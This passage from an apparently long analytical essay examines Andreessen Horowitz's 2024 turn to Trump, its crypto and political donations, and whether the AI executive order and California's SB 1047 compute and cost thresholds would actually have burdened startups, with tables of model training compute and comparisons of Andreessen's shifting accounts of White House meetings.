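
The firm had raised a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022 and called itself the largest crypto investor in the world. Horowitz said that the Biden administration had "basically subverted the rule of law to attack the crypto industry". The firm complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued companies one at a time instead of writing rules they could follow. Its best example was Biden's veto in May 2024 of a resolution that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, even though Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had voted for it.

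It was less clear that Trump would be better. Lopatto pointed out that the SEC's long case against the crypto company Ripple began during his first term, and that in 2021 he had called Bitcoin "a scam against the dollar". But by July 2024 Trump was openly courting crypto investors and was due to speak at a Bitcoin conference. Fortune noted that neither Andreessen nor Horowitz mentioned the fraud at the exchange FTX, whose collapse in late 2022 gave regulators good reason to look harder at the industry.

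The podcast did not discuss immigration, although the agenda included a request for more high-skilled immigration. Lopatto reported that in the 2018 fiscal year, during Trump's first term, the government refused almost 25 percent of applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. The rate had been about 13 percent the year before, and was 2 percent in 2022 under Biden. Trump had said in June 2024 that foreign graduates of American colleges should get green cards automatically, so the two men could have argued that he had changed his mind. Leaving immigration out made the comparison between Trump and Biden look more one-sided than it was.

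### Who would see them

Horowitz listed the Biden officials he and Andreessen had met, including Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They had tried and failed to meet Biden. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC, had turned down at least half a dozen requests, even after Horowitz persuaded a former MIT colleague of Gensler's to ask on their behalf. They said Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of crypto, had not met them either.

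On AI, they had plenty of access. Raimondo's department was responsible for the reporting requirements they objected to, and Sullivan was the president's chief adviser on national security, the main justification for those requirements. These officials heard their case and did not accept it. On crypto, Gensler, the most important regulator, would not meet them at all, possibly because his agency was still in court against Coinbase.

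Several observers thought the refusals mattered more than the policies. The political scientist Henry Farrell said in a panel discussion recorded that week that the two men seemed "genuinely, clearly quite hurt" (Hendrix, 2024, *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump*). Two years later, Techdirt concluded that the complaint "was never about policy" and quoted the investor Jason Calacanis, who had said Silicon Valley disliked Biden because he "didn't return their calls".

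Techdirt goes too far. The firm had published its objections to AI rules in 2023, and people who believe a policy will ruin their business naturally want to meet whoever is responsible for it. Calacanis was also speaking about investors in general. Farrell's own view was more careful. He saw a good deal of ordinary lobbying in the Little Tech campaign, but he thought Andreessen and Horowitz sincerely believed that entrepreneurs are the heroes of human progress, and so took any obstacle to them as an attack on progress.

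### The dinner and the Republican platform

Trump hosted Andreessen and Horowitz for a three-hour dinner at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. Zakrzewski and Alemany reported in *Elon Musk isn't the only tech leader*, a Washington Post article of January 2025, that Andreessen met Trump for the first time at the dinner and stayed the night. Chapman and Allison (2024) wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, a Bloomberg article, that Andreessen had already spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June. If both reports are right, he was helping Trump's campaign before they met. Horowitz was a friend of Trump's daughter Ivanka and her husband, Jared Kushner.

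On the podcast, Andreessen read out the Republican platform's passage on AI and said that he and Horowitz had "discussed all these topics and confirmed all this" with Trump. In the passage, the Republican Party (2024) promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". According to Techdirt, the two men seemed pleased that Trump had rewritten part of the platform after dining with them.

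The dates make this barely possible. Andreessen said the dinner was "10 days ago". He and Horowitz also discussed the July 13 shooting, so they must have recorded the episode between then and its release on July 16. That puts the dinner around July 4 to 6, if he was not rounding. Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* gives the dates on which the party adopted the text.

| Date | Event |
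|---|---|
| December 2, 2023 | Trump promises at a rally in Iowa to cancel the order |
| About July 4 to 6, 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz have dinner with Trump |
| July 5 | They publish "The Little Tech Agenda" |
| July 8 | A Republican committee adopts the platform |
| July 15 | Convention delegates adopt it, and Trump chooses JD Vance as his running mate |
| July 16 | Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump |

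The dinner therefore came a few days before the committee's vote, when the text could still have changed. But Trump had first made the promise seven months earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* quotes him telling the crowd in Cedar Rapids that he would cancel Biden's order "on day one". The Daily Caller News Foundation also reported the promise from that rally, which took place weeks before the Iowa caucuses.

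In Iowa, Trump justified his opposition to the order by claiming that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech. He made no argument about startups or innovation. The platform kept the reference to free speech and added the claim that the order "hinders AI Innovation", which was closer to Andreessen and Horowitz's view. They may have suggested this addition, but Trump had been raising money from other technology investors since at least June, and any of them could have suggested it too. Andreessen's word "confirmed" also suggests that he was checking a position Trump already held.

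The dates are more awkward for the agenda than for the platform, because Andreessen and Horowitz published their promise to support either party shortly before or after dining with Trump.

### Other investors

Axios, in *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024), described technology investors as once solidly Democratic, with a handful of Republican exceptions. Elon Musk endorsed Trump on the day of the shooting. The investor David Sacks had hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that raised $12 million for Trump. On July 17 he posted the names of 17 supporters from technology and finance, including Andreessen and Horowitz, and invited others to join them. Andreessen had invested in Vance's former venture capital firm, and Vance too had argued that AI rules would make it "harder for new entrants", as Improve the News recorded.

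Many other investors supported Kamala Harris. After Biden withdrew on July 21 and endorsed her, Leslie Feinzaig, who runs the Seattle venture firm Graham & Walker, started VCs for Kamala. By the end of the month, more than 100 venture capitalists had signed its pledge, including Vinod Khosla and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. They called themselves pro-business and pro-technology, and said their industry depended on strong democratic institutions.

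These people also made their living from startups, so an interest in startups did not by itself lead an investor to support Trump. Khosla and Hoffman had both backed OpenAI early, and someone who accepted Andreessen's theory might say they stood to gain from a closed market. But a16z owned shares in OpenAI too. The group was choosing between Trump and Harris, however, and some members might have agreed with Andreessen and Horowitz about Biden.

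### The money

The firm's largest political gifts of 2024 went to crypto committees. Election filings showed that by mid-July it had given $44 million to Fairshake, which supports or opposes candidates of either party based on their position on crypto. The filings attributed half to each founder, and Chapman and Allison reported that both men were among the ten biggest donors of the cycle. By the end of the cycle, the firm had given $47 million to Fairshake and its two affiliates, according to the Revolving Door Project. One affiliate supports Republicans and the other supports Democrats.

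The gifts to Trump were personal and much smaller. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a committee that supported Trump, and $844,600 to the Trump 47 Committee, which raised money jointly for the campaign and the Republican Party. The Free Press also found at least $4.5 million in public records. The firm spent nearly nine times as much on the crypto committees as Andreessen spent on Trump, so most of the money did not go toward electing Trump, and some of it helped Democrats. This does not prove that crypto mattered more to them than AI, because the AI industry had no comparable committee until 2025.

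In early October Horowitz told his staff in a memo that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant" donation to support Harris's campaign, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024). He called Harris "a great friend to both of us" and stressed that the gift was personal. The firm was not changing its position, he added, because Harris had not yet said what her technology policies would be. Her campaign had, however, said in August that she supported the tax increases in Biden's budget, including the one Andreessen had called the final straw.

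## Whether the 2024 rules would have protected large companies

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz mainly fought two AI rules, the 2023 executive order and SB 1047, California's bill on the safety of the largest models. If they were right, both would have burdened startups more than established companies. Both set numerical limits, so we can work out which companies they would have covered.

### The executive order's threshold

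The order's reporting duties, which Andreessen compared to an "OPEC of AI", applied to a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Researchers estimate the training computation of a language model with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than an average word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters.

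A week after the two men endorsed Trump, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 38 percent of the threshold, so one of the richest companies in the world could have used two and a half times as much computation without having to report a model.

A small company would have been much further below the threshold. A startup that trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, an ambitious project, would have used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Most startups fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch, which means they train it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or one forty-thousandth of the threshold.

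The research institute Epoch AI has estimated the computation behind many larger models, and its figure for Llama matches the calculation above.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical startup model, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| xAI's Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
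| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| xAI's Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

Some of these estimates are rough, especially the one for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI inferred from test scores. But even Mistral and xAI, two of the best-funded AI startups in a16z's portfolio, were well below the threshold in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to exceed it was Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order.

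xAI, the first company to cross the compute threshold, was a Little Tech company by a16z's definition. This supports the firm's case, because it shows that such a threshold can apply to a startup before it applies to Google. But xAI could easily have afforded to file a report.

The number of models that now exceed 10^26 FLOP is hard to determine and may be higher than outsiders can establish. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) pointed out that most companies that sell well-known models do not publish their training compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. In 2026 the largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

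The growing count supports a better objection, that a fixed threshold goes out of date. The computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If the hypothetical startup's training computation grew at that rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years. The Secretary of Commerce could have raised the threshold before then, but the order did not require it.

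Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, made a weaker version of this objection. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) argued that better algorithms would soon let developers match a 10^26 FLOP model with far less computation, and that the threshold would therefore cover many more small developers. Better algorithms would have the opposite effect, because a startup could build the same model with less computation and stay further below the threshold. Cheaper computing brings startups closer to it. If algorithms improve quickly, the danger is that the threshold misses capable models, which is a reason to regulate more companies.

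His interviewer, also from a16z, added that Apple's Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. The US government did restrict exports of fast computers in the 1990s, and those limits became outdated. But they were based on operations per second, while the thresholds for AI models are based on the total number of operations used in training. At about a billion operations a second, a G4 would need roughly three billion years to reach 10^26 operations.

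### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was a more serious proposal than the order because it would have made developers act on what they found. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The archive AGORA holds the final text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model trained from scratch would have been covered only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have taken on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with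 inflation.

A developer of a covered model would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down, both before training began
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
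- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

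The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, though it would not have required them to get a licence. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the penalty would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

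The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give startups and academic researchers an alternative to the large cloud providers. The plan would go ahead only if the legislature later funded it.

### The $100 million test

Wiener had added the cost test to keep startups out of the bill. In a 14-page letter of August 2, a16z (2024) replied that the test was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". As evidence, it said that many startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

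But a company doesn't spend everything it raises on one model. Epoch AI estimates that training at 10^25 FLOP still cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 to $3 an hour, that is $60 million to $95 million, so Meta's largest model would probably have fallen below both the cost and computation thresholds. An early-stage startup that routinely exceeded the cost threshold would probably have been spending more on each model than Meta spent on its largest.

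The letter also claimed that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, made it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover many startups. But because the bill's definition included a cost test, cheaper computing would have taken models out of its coverage. At the prices above, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have cost roughly $160 million to $240 million in 2024. If the price of computing fell by two-thirds, the same model would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

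Midha asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries, the cost of data or earlier training runs, and thought that small teams would struggle to answer such questions. The final text counted only the market price of the computing power used to train the model. Companies would still have disputed whether abandoned runs counted, but a company that had spent $5 million would have been far below the threshold either way.

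### Fine-tuning and the August amendments

a16z's case on fine-tuning was stronger when it wrote its letter than it was a month later. At the time, the bill covered models fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the cost. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded this threshold, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. This was a mistake, because their developers had used that much computation to train them from scratch. The threshold applied only to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, and no covered model existed yet.

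To reach the fine-tuning threshold, a company would have had to train a model of Llama's size on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as Meta used to train Llama.

The letter also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill had a category for lightly modified copies, "covered model derivatives", with no minimum size. But the duties fell on developers, and the final text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the limits. A startup that made a small change to a covered model would have had no duties as a developer.

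In mid-August a committee of the State Assembly amended the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. The final text dealt with several of a16z's complaints:

| a16z's complaint on August 2 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Company officers must certify risks under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement, with no perjury clause |
| The bill doesn't say what "reasonable assurance" of safety means | Developers must take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
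| Fine-tuned models are covered whatever they cost | Only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million counts |
| A new Frontier Model Division can redefine covered models | No such division, and the dollar amounts are fixed apart from inflation |
| The shutdown duty extends to models outside the developer's control | It applies only to models the developer controls |
| Competitors could obtain safety documents through public records requests | Documents given to the attorney general are exempt |

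Before the amendments, Wiener (2024) had disputed some of these complaints in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so nobody would go to jail for a wrong prediction about a model. He was right, and Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" was false. In its letter, a16z argued more carefully that an officer who has to swear to the size of a speculative risk will ask a lawyer what to include, and the lawyer will advise listing everything, which makes the document expensive and not very informative.

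Wiener understated the attorney general's power when he wrote that the state could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that, even after the amendments, the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred. It also worried that vague rules might draw auditors into matters unrelated to catastrophic risk. These concerns were reasonable, but the provisions would have affected companies that could spend $100 million on a model.

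a16z still opposed the bill after the changes. In December 2024 Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had campaigned most visibly against it, called it the worst of several hundred AI proposals in the country because it made developers liable for what others did with their models. He told Fortune that such liability was "maybe" worth considering for AI but would depart from 30 to 40 years of software policy. He conceded that as a venture capitalist he had "a bias", and that he should not have been driving the conversation.

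### Startups that build on open-weight models

The firm's best objection applied even after all the amendments. A startup that never trains a large model can still depend on one. If Meta publishes a model's weights, thousands of small companies can use the model without paying Meta or asking permission. A rule that applies only to Meta will therefore affect those companies if it makes Meta stop publishing weights.

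SB 1047 could have protected large companies that sell access to closed models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause critical harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut off anyone dangerous. But once a developer releases the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot take the model back. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would discourage open releases, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Startups would then have had to buy access from companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Google.

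Wiener answered that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's hands, and that the bill reserved a place for the open-source community on a new oversight board. The first point dealt with the shutdown problem, but neither dealt with Meta's potential liability.

How much startups would have lost depends on how many open-weight models the bill would have covered. For some time it would have covered none, so startups could have gone on using every open-weight model that existed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found that most large models with public weights were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, at most 1 percent of the bill's threshold. Even Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta announced in 2025, used an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the threshold.

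The effect would have come later, with open-weight models at the frontier, and it would partly have been what the bill intended. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur cause mass casualties, publishing the weights would be an irreversible mistake, however useful the model was to startups. If careful tests showed no such danger, the developer would have had a good defence in court. Some companies would still have held back harmless models out of caution. That would have harmed small companies, among others, and neither side had a good way to estimate how much.

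Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, an a16z portfolio company, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed and Chinese models took the lead anyway, so the bill could not have been the main thing holding American developers back.

### Who wanted the bill

Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture". If he was right, the largest AI companies would be expected to support it. OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic stated their positions in letters dated August 21, and The Markup reported the positions of Google, Meta and Y Combinator.

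| Company or group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules, not state ones |
| Google | Opposed | Thought California would become one of the "least favorable" places to develop AI |
| Meta | Opposed | Feared the bill would deter innovation and open releases |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs |
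| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Supported | Had long argued for regulating AI |
| a16z | Opposed | Expected harm to startups, open-source developers and California's economy |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders | Opposed | Thought vague language could "kill California tech" |

Microsoft also opposed the bill, according to The Markup. So did the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's main trade group (NVCA, 2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Researchers were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose startup World Labs had a16z as an investor, opposed it.

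This is close to the reverse of what the capture argument predicts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the companies most likely to train covered models, and they acted as if they expected to lose from the bill rather than profit from it. a16z's letter makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. It cites the opposition of "nearly every major developer" as a sign that the bill is bad, and several pages later warns that the bill's certification rules would work "to the benefit of big tech".

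The table is consistent with large companies wanting some regulation. OpenAI's letter praised the 2023 executive order and asked for federal rules on frontier models, and the year before the letter, its chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing. A company might well rather deal with a federal agency it expects to influence than with a state attorney general who can sue it. OpenAI may have been waiting for a better deal, as someone who believed in regulatory capture could say, but that is an argument against a federal licensing agency, and SB 1047 didn't create one.

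Anthropic is a better candidate for the bootlegger's role. It already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so the bill would have burdened it less than competitors without one. Anthropic complained in its letter that some companies had still not adopted such policies. But those competitors were other developers of very large models. Anthropic wrote that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while "largely exempting smaller players". Any advantage it sought would have been over companies such as Meta. Musk had less to gain, since his company was later the first known to train a model above the computation threshold.

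Many founders opposed the bill, which is evidence that startups were worried about it, and a16z did not invent that worry. Their opposition is weaker evidence that the bill would have harmed them, because the letter they signed misdescribed the perjury clause and they signed it before the August amendments.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

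Newsom's complaint about risky settings resembles a16z's view that the law should regulate uses of AI. But they disagreed about size. a16z had argued that the threshold would catch too many small companies, while Newsom worried that it would miss dangerous small models. A bill that addressed his concern would have covered more startups than SB 1047 did. The firm got the veto it wanted, but Newsom did not adopt its main argument.

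### Evidence from other regulation

Neither rule produced results that economists could study, so the closest available evidence is research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. That research supports a16z's general argument more than anything in the text of SB 1047 does.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they found that websites cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15 percent in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Across all suppliers, the effect faded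 by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 for their paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which of them will succeed. The researchers did not try to measure how much privacy people gained.

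A rule can strengthen large technology companies even when they did not ask for it, as Andreessen claimed in 2023 about compliance costs. But SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of companies, while GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with a free app.

A French example is closer to rules that begin at a certain size. Many of France's labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees, and an unusual number of companies stop growing at 49. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost, which was 3.4 percent of GDP in their main case. Workers bore most of it and large firms bore some. Small firms gained the most, because the laws burdened their bigger competitors but not them.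 A size threshold can therefore do serious economic damage without protecting incumbents.

There is less research on capture in AI policy. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence the questions that policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Interviews with 17 people can't establish how often this happens. Still, the campaign against SB 1047 fits their fear better than it fits Andreessen's, because the companies that would have had to obey the bill helped to stop it.

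### Thresholds based on revenue

Later bills tried to answer the complaint about startups. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". *SB 53 FAQs* stated that only xAI and OpenAI were then known to meet both the revenue and computation thresholds. Lawmakers later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

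New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies based on how much they had spent on training. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and lawmakers agreed to use revenue instead.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | More than 10^26 FLOP | None |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing more than $100 million | None |
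| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| RAISE Act, as passed | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing more than $100 million | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |

A revenue threshold suits a16z better than a spending threshold, because Perault objected that heavy computing costs can make an AI startup look large. A company with $1 billion from investors but no revenue would have only the basic duties under SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also points out that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Such liability was Casado's main objection to SB 1047.

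This exemption reduces safety because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that a16z backed in 2024, raised $1 billion before it had a product. A company like that could train a dangerous model years before it earned $500 million.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (It also stated that no current model meets the computation threshold, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.) According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a16z still objected to the bill because it thought the burden on AI companies was excessive and because it did not want states to regulate AI. The first objection is hard to explain as a defence of small companies, since nearly all the duties fall on companies with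 more than $500 million in revenue. The second, which became central to a16z's later campaign against state laws, is unrelated to company size.

### The joint statement with Microsoft

On November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement, *AI for startups*, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together", including on public policy. They wanted governments to regulate only when the benefits outweigh the costs, to count the burden on startups among those costs, and to target people who misuse AI. They also asked for legal protection for open-source models, more public data, and government purchasing that startups can compete for.

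Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was an unlikely partner for Andreessen Horowitz. In May 2023, the same month Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Smith published a Microsoft plan that called for licences for the most capable models. Andreessen's essay about bootleggers appeared less than two weeks later. The joint statement does not mention licensing, and its request that laws avoid "new barriers to business formation" is hard to reconcile with a licensing requirement. Microsoft may have changed its mind, or it may have seen that Congress was not going to create a licensing agency.

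Microsoft endorsed open-source AI, which the technology writer Siegler found interesting because Microsoft was a partner of OpenAI, whose leading models were closed. In return, a16z signed a passage about AI infrastructure that "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford" and that Microsoft promised to make available to startups. The two companies also agreed that copyright law should not stop AI developers from training on other people's work, which would help Microsoft and OpenAI at least as much as it would help a small developer.

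Startups and Microsoft have conflicting interests. Many startups rent computing from Microsoft and sell products that compete with its own, so they would benefit from cheaper cloud contracts or from limits on how Microsoft bundles AI with Office. The statement asks regulators not to favour any one platform, but proposes no restrictions on dominant companies. a16z and Microsoft had already been on the same side in California over the rules that a16z spent 2024 fighting.

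## Andreessen's accounts of the May 2024 meetings

Andreessen and Horowitz's most serious charge against the Biden administration rests on private conversations, not on the text of any rule. They said that officials in Washington told them in May 2024 what the government meant to do with AI. The evidence for their claim begins with the two men's own accounts, which differ.

Andreessen first described the meetings about two months later, on the July 16 podcast in which he and Horowitz endorsed Trump. After the election he told the story to the podcaster Joe Rogan and then to the journalist Bari Weiss. He told it again to the columnist Ross Douthat in The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, which first aired on January 17, 2025. Horowitz gave his own version a year later.

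| Version | Who spoke | What they said | How the teller presents it | Plan, forecast or threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 podcast, Horowitz | The "inner core" of the White House | Startups won't be important, and only a few companies will be able to build big models | Summary of what officials believed | Forecast |
| July 2024 podcast, Andreessen | The White House | The government will classify any area of mathematics that it thinks is heading in a bad direction | "Verbatim" | Threat |
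| Rogan, November 2024 | "They" | Two or three companies under full government control; "don't even start startups" | Officials' speech, not marked as exact or paraphrase | Plan, mixed with a forecast |
| Weiss, December 2024 | "They" | Don't fund AI startups; two or three companies in a "government cocoon"; mathematics classified if necessary | The advice as said "flat out", the cocoon as paraphrase | Plan, with a conditional threat |
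| Douthat, January 2025 | "Very senior people in the White House" | Two or three companies and "no start-ups"; mathematics classified if necessary | Officials' speech, not marked as exact or paraphrase | Plan for a second term, with a conditional threat |
| Horowitz, February 2026 | One unnamed man | The government can restrict mathematics, as it did nuclear physics | Officials' speech, not marked as exact or paraphrase | Claim about the government's powers |

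Andreessen did not always mention the meetings when he explained his politics. In a long Hoover Institution interview recorded in January 2025, Peter Robinson asked him how a loyal Democrat had become a Trump supporter. Andreessen talked about activist employees and the policing of speech on social media from 2013 onward, and later complained of a Biden "war on tech", but did not mention the May meetings.

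### Two or three companies

In July Horowitz described this as something officials believed. Techdirt quotes him saying that they "know that startups aren't going to be important", and that only a few companies "will be able to field big models". He thought they were wrong, and added that they had apparently "never heard of distillation", a technique for training a small, cheap model on the output of a large one. Distillation is a good reason to think that an official who expects training costs to squeeze out small companies has misjudged the technology, but it would be an odd answer to an official who had just said that the government would forbid those companies.

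Andreessen was harsher on the same podcast, where he warned of an "OPEC of AI". But he also asked whether the administration was acting from ignorance or malevolence, and whether it was setting up a cartel deliberately. If officials had told him in May that they would shield two or three companies from competition, he would already have known the answer. The question may have been rhetorical, but it sounds more like he was inferring where the policy would lead than repeating a plan officials had described to him.

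By November, Andreessen was saying that officials had a plan. The Washington Examiner column *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him telling Rogan that officials "were taking us through their plans", which amounted to "full government control". He said there would be two or three companies, all controlled by the government, and that the matter was "already finished".

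Andreessen went further with Weiss, telling her that officials had said they would "protect them from competition" and "dictate what they do", in a passage quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. He told Weiss he was paraphrasing when he reached the "government cocoon", so the image is probably his own. The sentences about protection and control follow directly and are also in the officials' voice, so it is hard to tell whether he was paraphrasing those too. MRC Free Speech America left out his remark about paraphrasing and printed the whole passage as what Biden officials had said.

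The promise of protection is the core of the capture argument. In July, Andreessen presented this protection as his own accusation, but in December he said the officials had announced it themselves. That would be a strange announcement, since governments that shelter favoured companies usually cite safety or national security.

In the version he gave Douthat, Andreessen leaves out the protection and makes the intention more explicit. In the extract published in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, officials say they will "make sure" that AI is confined to two or three large companies, which they will "directly regulate and control". They also say this is the agenda for Biden's second term, and that the days when people could simply start companies and release code on the internet "are over".

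### Advice not to fund startups

This claim seems to have entered the story later. Neither Fortune's report of the July podcast nor the extracts in Techdirt include any advice about starting or funding companies. The recording runs 90 minutes, so the two men may have mentioned it in a part that neither outlet covered. But they were telling founders that the administration endangered their companies, and if they had described an official saying so outright, a reporter would probably have quoted it.

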